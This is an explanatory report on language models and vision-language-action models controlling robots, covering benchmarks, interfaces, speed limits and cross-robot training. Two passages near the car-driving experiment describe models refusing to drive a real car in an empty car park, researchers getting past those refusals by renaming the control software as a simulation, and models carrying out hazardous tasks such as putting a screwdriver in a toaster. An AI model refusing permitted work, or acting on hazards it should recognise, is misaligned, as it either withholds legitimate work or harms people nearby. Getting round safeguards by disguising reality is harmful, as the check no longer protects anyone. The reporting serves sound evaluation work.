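Brooks also doubts that robots are learning the right thing. Researchers usually train a policy, a rule or network that turns what a robot senses now into its next action, but he suspects that people often follow a plan and adjust it by touch as they go. Some university groups are working on better data, and he mentions one at MIT that attaches a robot hand with touch sensors to a person's glove.

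The match and peg examples both show that people without feeling in their fingertips are slow and clumsy but usually succeed. Whether that counts against robots depends on the standard. A factory can tolerate a slow machine that works all night, but a robot that fumbles every match is plainly less dexterous than a person.

Binder mainly replies that most jobs don't need a human hand. A person has to grip a screwdriver, but an engineer can bolt one to a robot arm. Automatic screwdriving stations already detect a crossed thread from the resistance to turning. Designers can also change the product, for instance by adding pins that guide parts into place, so that a repair robot can replace a whole faulty module. He also reports that in 2025 Brooks's colleague Benjie Holson set robots a list of household tasks he thought they couldn't do. Within months the company Physical Intelligence had done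 most of them with cameras and simple grippers, though a harder list remained undone.

This only partly answers Brooks, who is criticising companies that promise a humanoid able to take over any manual job as it is now done. Those companies can't ask their customers to redesign the job. Binder wants to know whether industry could run without workers, even if jobs have to be redesigned.

An objection to both comes from *In good hands* (2024), which argues that even a very good brain can't handle objects well without suitable hands. Stopping a knife before it cuts into the table, or catching a package as it slips, requires responding within milliseconds. Binder himself expects trouble with floppy cables and with work that people do by feel, such as reaching a connector behind a panel. He guesses that if we had to automate everything today, we would fail at a few per cent of the tasks.

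The kind of work that makes up a few per cent of heavy industry may be a much larger share of another job. For example, a vet who reaches inside a cow to find out which leg the calf has folded back must work by touch, unable to see, on something soft, slippery and moving. Engineers can't redesign the animal to make the task easier.

### Robots as tools for a general model

An AI that could operate many machines would still have to be connected to them. Developers now mostly build a separate model for each type of robot and run it on the robot itself, so progress comes one machine at a time. *Robot-Use Agents* (Phillip Isola, 2026) describes an alternative in which a general-purpose language model uses a robot as it uses a calculator or a web browser. The robot sends its sensor readings to the model over the internet, and the model sends back commands.

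If this works, the ability to control robots could spread very fast. Owners would need only a software update that gives the model access to a robot's existing motors, sensors and chips. Each improvement to the model would reach every connected machine at once, from cars to factory arms. Engineers could add a machine by writing an interface instead of training a new specialist model.

Isola says that dedicated systems still control any one robot far better than such a model would. The model's commands arrive late because it is slow to generate them and the internet adds delays. The results may also be less reliable, which matters most where mistakes are dangerous, and hackers could exploit the connection. He thinks engineers will probably overcome the delays and unreliability.

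Anthropic took a step in this direction on 27 August 2026, when it released an early version of its Model Hardware Standard to selected laboratories and manufacturers. Each instrument normally has its own software, and specialists need weeks or months to connect several of them. Anthropic says the standard cuts this to hours or minutes. Each device gets a driver, a small program that translates simple commands such as "read" the temperature or "write" a new one. The driver also holds plain-language notes on facts that aren't available from the software, such as the weight of a robot arm, and turns them into a reference file for the AI. An AI can read this file when it first uses a device, as the vet read the manual for her scanner.

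The control interface is the level at which a model commands a machine, and it can range from motor forces to instructions in words. Here the model can choose to send single commands or to write a program that runs the device without it, which helps with the problem of speed. In one test, Claude moved a laser, checked the beam through a camera and tried again until it understood the effect of each adjustment. It then wrote a program that aligns the laser with a single command. At the quantum computing company QuEra, an AI agent developed a controller that restores a laser to its exact frequency 99.3 per cent of the time without human help.

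These results are impressive, but the instruments already take precise electronic commands, so they are little evidence of dexterity. Physical understanding was a weakness even in the laboratory. Researchers at Genentech had to explain to Claude that some errors came from foam in the samples, not a software bug. The standard works with models from any company, but *Anthropic makes first move into physical AI* (Forlini, 2026) reports that some equipment has no programming interface and can't yet connect. An old loader with hydraulic levers is unlikely to have such an interface.

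### Whether physical skill belongs in the definition

Some people would leave the ability to operate machinery out of the definition of general intelligence. Hassabis's definition, for example, covers only cognitive abilities. A sensible reason for this is that nobody would say the writer Christopher Nolan lacked general intelligence because quadriplegia kept him from driving a crane, and it would be odd to hold an AI system to a stricter standard.

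In *The Path to AGI Goes through Embodiment*, Tan and Jaiswal (2023) consider a version of this view in which learning, planning and reasoning belong to AGI, while navigation and movement control belong to robotics. They reply that by the same logic we could remove vision and then language from AGI, until only abstract reasoning was left. They also argue that planning can't be separated from the body. A system can't choose a route through a building without knowing whether its robot will fit under the doorways and whether the floor will hold it.

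The doorway example shows that a planner needs facts about the robot, but the planner could read them in a file like the one Anthropic's standard produces, without having learned to walk. Tan and Jaiswal make a better point about evidence when they predict that most careful researchers won't be convinced that a system is an AGI until it has controlled a robot for a long time in uncontrolled surroundings, because written questions leave out most of what can go wrong. But this prediction is about what would persuade people, and a system could have an ability before it had convinced anyone.

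Much of the disagreement goes away if the definition separates having a body from being able to learn to use one. A model with no robot attached lacks equipment, but it may still be able to learn to use it. If a model has a working crane, a clear view of the load and as many hours of practice as a human trainee, and still can't lift a beam safely, it lacks an ability that people have. A definition based on the range of human learning should count that as a gap, even if it doesn't require the model to have its own equipment.

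## General-purpose language models at the controls of robots

Researchers have begun letting language models practice controlling machines, mostly robots. They connect a model to a machine, describe a task, and count how many of its attempts succeed. Anthropic writes that its models' progress with robots came from general scaling, not from a concerted effort to teach them robotics. If that is right, much of these models' skill with robots transferred from other subjects.

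### How a language model drives a robot

A language model controls a robot much as it controls a computer, through a harness that repeats one cycle. Suppose a robot arm has to put a plate on a stove. The harness sends the model the instruction, a camera image and readings from force sensors in the gripper. The model outputs the next command, perhaps seven numbers: three for how far to move the gripper in each direction, three for how far to turn it, and one to open or close it. The arm makes that small movement, the camera takes another picture, and the cycle starts again. A single task can take hundreds of commands.

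The model has to estimate the plate's position from the picture. If the estimate is off by two centimetres, the gripper may miss the plate, and the model then has to recognise the miss in the next picture and correct it.

How hard all this is depends on the control interface. Researchers have tried four main kinds.

| Interface | What the model produces | What moves the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Direct control | Motor forces (torques) or small gripper movements, one step at a time | The model's own commands |
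| Written controller | A program that turns sensor readings into motor commands | The program, at full speed |
| Self-trained policy | A scoring rule, a small network and a training plan | The network, after hours of trial and error in simulation |
| Ready-made policy | Instructions such as "walk forward", or corrections to proposed movements | A network that other people have already trained |

Supervising a ready-made policy is a fair test of whether an AI can operate machinery as people do, since a crane driver doesn't set the hydraulic pressure either. Setting motor forces is more like a baby learning to control its limbs.

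Early systems, such as SayCan, which Google researchers released in April 2022, used language models only for planning. According to Williams (2026) in *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, SayCan's language model could work out that cleaning up a spill begins with getting a rag and going to the spill, and that a placemat would make a poor rag. Other software had to turn "pick up a rag" into movements, which was the harder problem. For this reason, the roboticist interviewed in Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* used to doubt that language models were much use to robots. They could list the steps for making tea, but he considers that the easy part.

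Even the planning often went wrong in real rooms. The AI testing company Andon Labs put several models from 2025 in charge of a robot vacuum cleaner with ready-made commands for moving, turning and taking pictures. The tasks came from the request "pass the butter" and included working out which delivered package probably contained the butter. Jacobs reports in *LLMs tried to run a robot in the real world* that the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed 40 per cent of the tasks, while people using the same robot completed 95 per cent.

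### Anthropic's tests on several bodies

The most detailed comparison of the four interfaces is *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic published in July. The team tested twelve language models on a suite of tasks called Embody. The simulated bodies include some very simple machines, a four-legged robot with 12 joints, a humanoid with 29, and a robot arm on a fixed base. The team also let models steer a real four-legged robot around an office.

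In the tests with simple machines and legged robots, the harness paused the simulator while the model produced its next command. Without the pause, most models would have failed just because they were slow, so these results show what the models could do if they ran much faster than they do now. The harness let the simulator run during the arm tests, since an arm on a fixed base can't fall over between commands.

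One of the simple tasks, balancing a pole upright, is a standard exercise in machine learning, so the models had probably read many solutions to it. The researchers therefore invented TwinFlipper, a game that resembles pinball. The player controls a set of flippers and tries to keep a ball above a certain height for as long as possible. Controlled bounces keep it up much longer than the seemingly obvious approach of hitting it as hard as possible.

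On first attempts at the pole and the pinball game, newer Claude models did about as well as older ones on average. They did better on later attempts, when they used what had gone wrong to change their approach. This is better evidence of learning than a high first score, particularly in a game no model had seen before. But the newer models had this advantage mainly when writing controllers, and all the models played badly when they worked the flippers directly.

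Models usually did worse when they trained a policy than when they wrote a program. To train a policy, a model has to express the goal as a score, set up the simulation and wait to see whether its choices were sensible. TwinFlipper was an exception for OpenAI's GPT-5.4, the only model that consistently trained a competent player.

Legged robots are much harder to control, because a small error in one joint can tip the robot over. Several models wrote programs that balanced the four-legged robot for nearly two seconds, about the full length of the test. Claude Opus 4.6 could also keep it upright by direct control, but could not get it to stand up from the ground. No model got the humanoid up from the floor in any trial with any interface, although newer models were better at balancing it once it was standing.

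The arm had to do kitchen tasks such as putting a plate on a stove. Each model made 200 attempts under direct control and succeeded in between 0 and 5.5 per cent of them. Claude Mythos Preview did best, with 11 successes. In many of the failed attempts, the models completed some of the steps. Opus 4.6 was much more likely than Opus 4 to reach, touch and grip the right object before failing.

Averaged over almost all the bodies and tasks, the score rose from 0.115 for Opus 4 to 0.389 for Mythos Preview, a large improvement between models from the same company. But the average combines seconds spent balancing with success at putting plates on stoves, so it is a better guide to the direction of progress than to what a model can do in a kitchen.

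The researchers gave the model a simple tool, a small red X on the picture from the camera on the arm's gripper. The model could move the X, and the tool identified the object at that point and gave its distance. On a subset of ten tasks, this raised Mythos Preview's success rate from 6 to 32 per cent (from 3 to 16 of 50 attempts). The model was no better at moving the arm, so many of its earlier failures must have come from errors in locating objects. Pictures showing the depth of the whole scene hardly helped, perhaps because they gave the model far more information than it needed at once.

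### Supervising a ready-made policy

The researchers also paired the language models with MolmoAct, a vision-language-action model (VLA), which maps camera images and an instruction directly to robot movements. MolmoAct proposed each movement of the arm, and the language model could accept, change or replace it.

Every language model completed far more kitchen tasks this way than by direct control. But every one also did worse than MolmoAct did alone.

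Even a capable supervisor can lower the score of a policy that is nearly always right, because there are far more successes to spoil than failures to fix. In a made-up example, a policy succeeds in 90 of 100 attempts on its own. The supervisor interferes in 20 of the attempts that were going well and ruins 10 of them. It also interferes in all 10 that were going to fail and rescues 2. The total falls from 90 to 82, even though the supervisor noticed every failure.

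This seems to be roughly what happened to Mythos Preview. It was the strongest model at direct control, but on these tasks it was a worse supervisor than Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 because it overruled MolmoAct too often.

The researchers then made up three new kitchen tasks that MolmoAct never completed in their trials. Several language models supervising MolmoAct did better on these than MolmoAct alone, and Mythos Preview solved a significant share. The comparison is slightly biased toward the language models, because they could not do worse than a policy that never succeeded, and each model made only 36 attempts. But the successes are evidence that a general-purpose model can sometimes supply what a specialist lacks on an unfamiliar task.

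The newer Claude models also followed MolmoAct's proposals less often on the new tasks, where the proposals were bad, than on the familiar ones. Older models followed them about equally often on both. These results suggest that newer models are getting better at judging when to leave the policy alone, though Mythos Preview's interference shows that they often misjudge it.

### Keeping track of where the robot is

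When a ready-made policy handles the walking, a model only has to decide where to go. Berman and colleagues tested models this way on eleven navigation tasks for the four-legged robot, including mazes, a search for a hidden ball and a walk home from memory. Mythos Preview again had the best score, 54 out of 100.

The models could often find something they could see but had much more trouble remembering where they were. A compass reading, a single number in degrees, helped every model more reliably than extra camera aids did. A camera view from behind the robot helped the two newest Claude models, but it had no effect on most of the others or made them slightly worse.

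The real robot showed similar weaknesses. Grok 4.1 Fast saw the table it was looking for reflected in a glass door and drove the robot at the door until someone stopped it. Opus 4.6 had a small cross in the centre of its camera view to help it steer. It detected a bin slightly to the left of the cross and judged that the way was clear, and the robot walked into the bin and dragged it for a couple of metres. No model completed a lap of the office corridors. The models missed openings, turned too far or not far enough, and then often headed back the way they had come.

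In one task, the models had to plan a whole route along an L-shaped corridor from a map, with no camera. Practice runs helped all of them, and Mythos Preview needed only one to do well. But on a longer course, neither Mythos Preview nor Opus 4.7 reached the end, even after twenty practice runs. The researchers concluded that the models had learned particular sequences of moves rather than how to plan routes in general.

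The models also seemed to gain little from remembering earlier steps in a long task. In some of the arm tests, the harness deleted most of the record of the task so far, keeping the opening and the most recent steps. Only Opus 4.6 did significantly worse. A person knows an unfamiliar loader better after an hour of using it than after ten minutes, but these models showed little sign of building up that kind of knowledge.

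Giving the models more time to reason made little difference in most tests and sometimes worsened the results. Mythos Preview was an exception in the navigation tasks, where its score ranged from 40 to 54 depending on the reasoning setting.

### The speed gap

Stopping the simulator hid how slow the models were. Berman and colleagues estimate that balancing a legged robot in real time takes about 83 commands a second. Without extended reasoning, the models produced one command every 2.5 to 5 seconds, which is about 200 to 400 times too slow.

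If a rigid pole as tall as the humanoid, about 1.3 metres, starts one degree from upright, it hits the floor in roughly a second and a half. Even the fastest of these models could not send a second command in that time. With extended reasoning, Opus 4.6 and 4.7 typically took 15 to 60 seconds per command.

A model can avoid the problem by writing a controller, as Claude did for the laser, or by using a ready-made walking policy. Both work well for events that somebody anticipated, but help less when the right response requires immediate judgement, as when an animal kicks or a load begins to slip.

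Slowness matters less for an arm that can stop between movements. Epoch AI, a research group, says robots typically take three to ten times as long as people but can make up for this by working 20 hours a day. At a third of a person's speed, a robot working those hours would do nearly seven hours of human work a day, and at a tenth it would do two. A robot can be much slower than that if its model pauses for several seconds before every small movement.

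### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's launch demonstrations of GPT-6 Astra included detailed three-dimensional designs, and people wondered whether the model could also control robots well. Thijs Simonian, an OpenAI employee, gave the model a cheap robot arm, some paintbrushes and a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge. By the fifth try, the model had used the arm to paint a very good copy.

Astra could control a robot more directly than earlier general-purpose models. It specified the exact positions the gripper should move to, without a robotics model to turn its instructions into movements. It briefly ranked first on RoboDojo, a set of 42 simulated robot tasks, ahead of specialised models such as π0.5, an earlier relative of the laundry-folding π0.7 model. But it paused for seconds at a time between moves, which Williams considers far too slow for most robot work.

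Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* looks at where Astra gained its points. Astra did very well on tasks that need some general knowledge but only simple movements, such as arranging number tiles to form the largest possible number. It struggled on tasks that need precise movements, such as putting tubes in a rack, and the best specialised models did better on those. Another model might have come first if the benchmark had included a couple more tasks that need precise movements.

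This is a realistic case of the problem in Majumdar's theorem, where the mix of tasks decides which system counts as general. As far as the published account shows, nobody chose the RoboDojo tasks to favour language models, but a small change in the mix could have reversed the result. The organisers have since separated the scores of agents like Astra from those of specialised robot models. That makes each ranking easier to interpret, but it removes the direct comparison that made Astra's result interesting.

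Tests on real robots show the same unevenness. Robocurve, an independent evaluator, had Astra use a pair of robot arms to put a red block in a bowl. Astra succeeded in 19 of 20 attempts, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 succeeded in 8. On a harder task, Astra succeeded in only 2 of 20 attempts, according to Berliner Zeitung's *Dieser KI-Roboter räumt eine fremde Küche auf*.

The same article describes HomeBody, a system from Stanford and Caltech in which Astra directed a humanoid in a kitchen the robot had not seen before. The robot first explored the room and built a simulated copy of it to remember where things were. Astra then chose among five ready-made skills, such as gripping an object or opening a drawer, and specified where to use them, while a laptop calculated how the arms should move. The robot threw away spoiled milk and fetched medicine from a drawer. HomeBody avoids two of the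 weaknesses in Anthropic's tests because it stores the layout outside the model and leaves the fast calculations to other software. But the team has shown only two tasks in one laboratory kitchen, and parts of the video play at 14 times normal speed.

In another experiment, Astra had to steer a real car, a 2022 Toyota Corolla, between cones in a car park using camera images from the car, while a person sat ready to brake. On its second attempt, it covered the 134.7-metre course in 5 minutes 22 seconds, about 1.5 kilometres an hour, or less than a third of walking pace. Srugim's *נתנו למודלי AI שונים לנהוג ברכב אמיתי* reports that the three other models in the test never finished. In one run of about 190 seconds, the car moved for only 31 seconds and spent the rest waiting for instructions. The 17-year-old in LeCun's example would do better after one lesson, though Astra's only practice in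 this car was its first attempt.

Some of the models refused to drive the car, even in an empty car park. The researchers overcame the refusals by renaming the control software to suggest that it was a simulation. A person in the driving seat would know that the car was real, and a model that can't tell lacks an ability that is important for physical work.

Robocurve found a similar weakness when it tested whether models recognise danger in front of them. Origo's *Nyugtalanító kísérlet* (2026) describes five tasks, including pushing a metal screwdriver into a toaster, mixing liquids labelled as bleach and ammonia, and using a knife on a doll. Three models each attempted every task 20 times with real robot arms. Claude Fable 5.1 refused the doll task every time but raised no safety objection to the others. Astra refused for safety reasons only twice in 100 attempts.

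These household hazards are common knowledge, so the language models have almost certainly read about them. Only the doll task's instruction contained a violent word, so Fable may have been responding to the wording more than to the scene. Robocurve used only five situations and one wording for each, so other instructions might have produced more refusals. But the results suggest that a model can have useful knowledge but not apply it when its output moves a robot arm instead of answering a question.

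### Newer models and better controls

On 25 November 2026, the testing company Artificial Analysis released a benchmark that put nine language models in charge of a simulated humanoid robot. Each model wrote programs to direct it, while a separate controller kept it balanced. The models had five practice runs at each of ten household and industrial tasks, and could save notes for later. The benchmark then tested them in rooms with different layouts and lighting.

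In Laurente-Ticong's *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*, GPT-6.2 Astra came first with 71.0 out of 100, up from 46.1 for the original GPT-6 Astra. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 57.5, nearly twice Fable 5.1's 29.1. These gains came within months and are very large for updates to existing models.

The best model completed 61 of its 100 attempts, but it scored 71 per cent because the scores include marks for unfinished work. It always succeeded with a toy piano, an abacus and a conveyor belt, and all nine models got full marks for walking through a warehouse without disturbing the packages. But no model got any laundry into the washing machine, and in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, the models put away only five dishes in total. Whenever a model got a box onto a shelf, the robot had pressed the box between its palms instead of gripping it with its fingers. In a separate trial with a breakable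 dish, seven of the nine models broke it at least once, although they had been warned that it was fragile.

The pattern is similar to Astra's on RoboDojo. The models have improved quickly at choosing what to do and where to go, but much less at using hands. A model can therefore complete many more tasks than before and still be unable to do any job that depends on a good grip.

How much a model achieves also depends on the software that people provide. The Decoder's *AI models fail at robot control without human-designed building blocks* reports a test by Nvidia and several universities in which twelve models wrote programs to control robots. In a single attempt, no model matched the reliability of programs written by people, and even the best models failed without ready-made functions to build on.

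Robocurve measured how much improved controls can help by asking the original Astra to stand three bottles upright with real robot arms. Astra first used its usual controls, then new ones that let it change the arms' speed and send several commands at once. Robocurve allowed the same number of calls to the model in each case.

| | Original controls | New controls |
|---|---|---|
| Successes | 5 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
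| Typical time (median) | 16.6 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Average cost of running the model | $164.34 | $12.72 |

The robots and the model stayed the same, so the gain must have come from the controls, though ten attempts with each is a small sample. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, had helped build the new tools. That supports Byrnes's idea of a general system that makes what it lacks, except that people decided what was needed and started the work. Even with the new controls, four minutes is slow for a job that takes a person a few seconds.

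### Whether general models will replace robot models

Some roboticists now expect one large model to handle both reasoning and movement. Chong Zhang, a doctoral student at ETH Zurich, told Williams it was "totally possible" for a single model to reason very well and produce very good movements. Isola thinks the old objections to using language models as robot controllers, including the models' poor sense of space, are beginning to weaken.

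Zeyu Shen, a doctoral student at Princeton, doubts that Astra will take over. It reacts too slowly to sudden changes and is far too large to run on the robot. A robot that depends on a distant computer also needs a smaller onboard model in case the internet connection fails. Aditya Ramabadran, who worked on the car experiment, expects specialised driving systems to remain the practical choice for the foreseeable future because they are faster, cheaper and have far more experience of real roads.

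Much of this disagreement is about where the computing happens and how fast it is. These are serious obstacles to selling a robot, but they could shrink without any change in what the models understand. The trouble with gripping is harder to explain by speed, because in the simulated kitchens the arm could wait as long as the model needed, and direct control still failed more than nine times in ten.

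General models may also help to build the specialised ones. Williams expects roboticists to use Astra to create simulated rooms and examples for training other robot models. A large model could learn a task slowly, then pass on what it had learned to a small, fast network on the robot. The small network would control the robot's movements without having to learn everything from people's demonstrations.

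## Robot models trained on many different bodies

Most specialised robot models are vision-language-action models (VLAs), like the MolmoAct policy in Anthropic's tests. Developers used to train each one for a single kind of robot. Many now train one model on recordings from lots of different robots, hoping that skills learned on one body will carry over to others, as a person's skills do when they switch to a new machine.

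### How a VLA works

Google's RT-2, announced in July 2023, was the first vision-language-action model (VLA) and is still the easiest to understand. The newsletter Understanding AI credits it with starting the current boom in robotics. Its developers took a vision-language model, which had learned from the web how to answer questions about pictures, and trained it further on recordings of robots. To make those recordings, workers had remotely controlled 13 robots over 17 months through more than 130,000 small tasks, such as opening a drawer or picking something up.

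After this training, RT-2 produced movements the way a chatbot produces words. Like the language models now used to drive robots, it repeatedly took in a picture and issued a command, which it wrote as a short string of numbers.

In one test, researchers put a can of Coca-Cola near photographs of three celebrities and told the robot to move it to Taylor Swift. The robot did so, although she appeared in none of the recorded demonstrations. The model had learned her appearance from the web and how to move objects from the demonstrations. It applied knowledge from pictures and text to a physical task, but the movement itself was of a kind that operators had demonstrated many times.

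RT-2 was also clumsy, partly because it was slow. An arm needs about 50 commands a second to move smoothly, and even the smallest version of RT-2 produced only about five. Later VLAs use *action chunking*, which means producing several future commands at once. Many also have a second, smaller network, called an action module or action expert, used only to produce these commands.

Physical Intelligence's π0.7, from April 2026, has both. It joins a vision-language model with about four billion parameters to an action module with 860 million (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026). The vision-language model processes the camera images, the positions of the robot's joints and the instruction. The action module uses the results to produce the next 50 commands, which last one second on most of the company's robots. The robot carries out the first 15 or 25 while the model prepares a new batch. Producing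 a batch takes between 38 and 127 milliseconds on a high-end chip, whereas the language models in Anthropic's tests took seconds to produce a single command.

Training adjusts the parameters to make this quantity as large as possible, averaged over all the recordings:

log π(a | o, C)

Here a is the next sequence of commands in the recording, o is the recent camera images and joint positions, and C is the prompt, such as "clean up the kitchen". The model, π, assigns a probability to each possible sequence of commands. Training makes the recorded commands more probable in situations like the recorded one. The action module can't calculate these probabilities exactly, so the developers use an approximation.

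The model has to work with probabilities because there is often more than one good movement. Suppose half the operators reached past a mug 10 centimetres to its left and half 10 centimetres to its right. A network that learned the average would drive the gripper into the mug. The action module avoids this with flow matching, a method that starts with random commands and adjusts them in a few steps (five in π0.7) until they form one plausible movement, to the left or to the right.

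### What makes bodies hard to share

The same command can have different effects on two robots. If one arm is 50 centimetres long and another is a metre long, turning the shoulder joint by ten degrees moves the first gripper about 9 centimetres and the second about 17. The arms may also differ in weight, number of joints, camera positions and how many commands they accept each second. A model that copied joint movements from one arm to the other would miss most of the objects it reached for.

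One remedy is a common format for actions. The model can specify where the gripper should go instead of the joint angles, and ordinary software then calculates the angles for that particular arm. "Ten centimetres forward" means the same on both arms, but an arm may be unable to reach the position or may hit something on the way. Ai and colleagues compared the two formats on tasks that required earlier models to switch robots, and found no clear advantage for gripper positions. They trained π0.7 on both, with a label in the prompt specifying which to use.

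Different robots also need commands of different lengths. A six-jointed arm with a gripper takes seven numbers per command, and two such arms take 14. A network usually has a fixed number of outputs, so developers can pad the shorter commands with zeros that the robot ignores. Some also give the model a label that identifies the robot's body, so that it can learn to move each robot differently.

Cameras and timing need similar adjustments. π0.7 accepts up to four camera views, and its training randomly leaves out the rear view so the model can handle robots without one. The model outputs commands in batches of 50, which last one second on a robot that takes 50 commands a second and 2.5 seconds on one that takes 20.

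A different approach is to predict what the scene should look like next. A picture of a folded sleeve is a useful goal for almost any robot arm. The model must then work out which commands would get its own robot from the current image to that one, a problem called inverse dynamics. For π0.7, a separate model with 14 billion parameters generates these *subgoal images* and replaces them at least every four seconds. Because this model has learned from web images and videos of people, it can depict situations that are rare in the robot data.

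Some developers have replaced the vision-language model with a video model. NVIDIA's *Pretrained to Imagine, Fine-Tuned to Act* calls the result a *world-action model*. The model learns from video how scenes change over time, and developers then adapt it to output the robot's commands as well.

The first large test of sharing data between robots was Open X-Embodiment, a collaboration of 21 institutions that pooled recordings from 22 kinds of robots in 2023. Training on the pooled data improved performance on several of the robots that had contributed to it, so experience from other bodies could help. Later researchers asked whether a robot could do a task that only other robots had practised.

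### π0.7 and the shirt-folding test

Physical Intelligence had earlier built separate specialist models for making espresso, folding laundry and building cardboard boxes, refining each one by trial and error. Ai and colleagues report that a single π0.7 model matched the specialists' success rates on these jobs. On box building and the harder laundry, it also succeeded more times per hour than the specialists.

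But π0.7 had learned partly from recordings of those same specialists at work, much as Gato had. When the researchers trained a version without recordings of robots working on their own, it did worse on all these jobs. That π0.7 matched the specialists is good evidence that one network can perform many tasks at a specialist's level, but weaker evidence that developers can do without the specialists.

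The training data for π0.7 also included failures and clumsy attempts, which would normally teach a model to be clumsy. The developers labelled the recordings with the length of the attempt, a quality score from 1 to 5, and whether the robot was making a mistake. When they run the model, they ask for quality 5, no mistakes and a fast time. To test the labels, they trained models with and without them on the best 30, 50 and 80 per cent of their laundry recordings, and on all of the recordings. Performance kept improving as they added worse recordings with labels, but could decline when the labels were left out.

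Variety in the data mattered too. Removing the fifth of the data with the most varied tasks hurt performance on unfamiliar short tasks far more than removing a random fifth. A robot model's breadth therefore seems to depend on the variety of tasks in its training data as well as the amount of data.

In one test, the model controlled a pair of UR5e industrial arms, which stand on either side of the table and are longer and much heavier than the arms the company had used to record laundry folding. The training data included some recordings of UR5e arms doing other jobs, but none of them folding laundry. With subgoal images, the model folded shirts on the UR5e arms with an 80 per cent success rate.

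Ten of the company's most experienced teleoperators tried the same job for comparison. They averaged 375 hours of practice on various robots and were experienced with the lighter arms, but had never folded a shirt with the UR5e pair. Each made three attempts without a warm-up, and together they succeeded 80.6 per cent of the time. With partial credit for partly finished shirts, they scored 90.9 per cent and the model scored 85.6 per cent.

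A success rate of about 80 per cent over only 30 attempts could reflect a true rate from roughly 61 to 92 per cent, so people and the model could be much less evenly matched than they look. The people would probably also have improved quickly with practice. Still, this is one of the few experiments to give people and a robot model the same unfamiliar machine and the same amount of practice, and they did about equally well.

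The model adapted the recorded movements to the UR5e arms. Operators of the lighter arms had often tilted the gripper to press the cloth against the table before lifting it. The model instead gripped the cloth from straight above, which better suits the shape and position of the UR5e arms. A person makes the same sort of change when switching tools.

### The air fryer

Physical Intelligence also tested π0.7 on cooking a sweet potato in an air fryer, a task the company had not deliberately collected any recordings of. When the instruction was only to load the sweet potato into the air fryer, the robot completed just part of the task after a few false starts. It did much better when a person talked it through the steps, with instructions such as "pick up the sweet potato" and "open the air fryer".

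The researchers then trained a second model on the instructions from several coaching sessions, which gives π0.7 its next step. With this model, the robot could load the air fryer without a person's help. Across five tasks taught this way, the robot did roughly as well alone as with live coaching. Nobody had to record new movements because the robot learned the tasks from words.

Physical Intelligence's announcement, *π0.7* (2026), presents this as an early sign of *compositional generalisation*, the ability to combine familiar skills into a new one. After a long search of the training data, the company found two recordings of a robot closing an air fryer, along with some from DROID, a public collection of robot recordings. The company considers these recordings quite different from what the robot did with the sweet potato.

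The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* disagrees. In the DROID clip, a robot arm opens an air fryer's drawer and puts a bottle inside, which is almost the same task as putting in a sweet potato. Researchers have long had a similar worry about language models, which may answer a test question well because their training data included a very similar one.

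Ai and colleagues concede that with so much data they can't always tell which tasks are new to the model. They accept that the model may be "remixing" skills from other situations, but argue that this is what compositional generalisation means and that it is just as useful to the robot's owner.

The DROID clip makes the air fryer a poor example of inventing a new task. But the arm in the clip has a different body from the mobile robot that handled the sweet potato, so the model still had to transfer the skill from one body to the other. Its failure without coaching also suggests that it hadn't simply memorised the whole job. But a person put the steps in order during the coaching, so the model did only part of the combining. Retraining the model without the air-fryer recordings and repeating the test would help to separate these explanations.

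A less famous experiment in the technical report is more convincing. In the company's recordings, robots clearing a table always put rubbish in the bin and dishes in a tub. When told to do the opposite, π0.7 did far better than earlier models. It could also move food from a microwave to a fridge, although every recording of that task showed food going from the fridge to the microwave, but it could do this only with subgoal images. The movements in both tasks were familiar, but copying the nearest recording would have produced the wrong result.

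Ai and colleagues report that success rates often exceed 90 per cent on tasks in the training data but fall to between 60 and 80 per cent on new tasks or new pairings of task and robot.

### Claims about robots a model has never seen

The model had already trained on data from UR5e arms, though not on folding shirts with them. In October 2026 a start-up called Dream Labs claimed that its first product, Dream-1, can control a new robot without any recordings from it. Dream-1 is a world-action model that customers use over the internet for as little as $3 an hour. Dream Labs' *Zero-Shot to New Robots* (2026) describes it as controlling unfamiliar robots even on tasks it was never shown.

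Dream Labs' evidence is mainly video of Dream-1 controlling 27 unfamiliar robots in simulation and others in real rooms, including the PR2, a research robot from 18 years ago. Outside testers contributed clips from a dozen sites. Robocurve's clip shows the same bottle-standing task it gave Astra. The simulated clips are a selection of up to five runs per robot, so they show that the model can succeed on these bodies but not how often it fails. Dream Labs itself describes "early signs" of this ability.

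Dream-1 also works with a narrower range of bodies than the headline suggests. It controls robots that have two arms and simple two-fingered grippers. According to 吕 (2026), in *机器人行业“鸡生蛋”难题，被前英伟达团队撕开一道口子*, it doesn't cover walking, dexterous hands or whole-body control. The model specifies where the grippers should go but doesn't plan the path of the entire arm, so it may fail near obstacles or joint limits, or on an unusually shaped arm. Its average score in the company's own evaluation was 59 per cent. Customers who need more can send in a few demonstrations and get a version tuned to their robot.

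Dream-1's claim is therefore about new robots from one family. That is useful, but controlling a different kind of robot is a bigger step, just as a person who has driven several makes of car can usually drive another but would have more to learn to use a crane.

Models that first learn from people might be able to transfer skills between bodies that differ more. Dyna Robotics (2026) trained its DYNA-2 model on more than a million hours of first-person video of people, equivalent to about 170 years of waking life, with no robot recordings at first. The company says the model then needed only 13 minutes of further data to twist open a bottle cap with a pair of five-fingered robot hands. Rodney Brooks's objection that video doesn't record what hands feel also applies to this method, and opening one bottle cap isn't enough evidence to answer it.

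### RoboDojo

Most of these results come from the companies that built the models, on tasks they chose. *RoboDojo* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 robot policies, including π0.5 but not π0.7, under the same conditions. The benchmark has 42 simulated tasks for a pair of robot arms and 18 real tasks for three pairs of arms from different product lines. No company helps run the official evaluation.

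The simulated tasks fall into five groups. This table gives the success rate of the best policy in each group, which is not always the same one, and of human experts who teleoperated the simulated arms.

| Group | What the tasks test | Best policy | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalization | Doing a familiar task, half the time with new objects, lighting, backgrounds and clutter | 9.3% | 87.8% |
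| Precision | Fine movements, such as putting tubes into narrow holes | 12.0% | 64.0% |
| Long-horizon | Finishing a series of steps, such as sorting many objects | 14.9% | 74.3% |
| Memory | Using something seen earlier, such as the order in which another arm packed a basket | 12.1% | 74.3% |
| Open | Following new instructions that need skills from other tasks | 1.7% | 79.8% |

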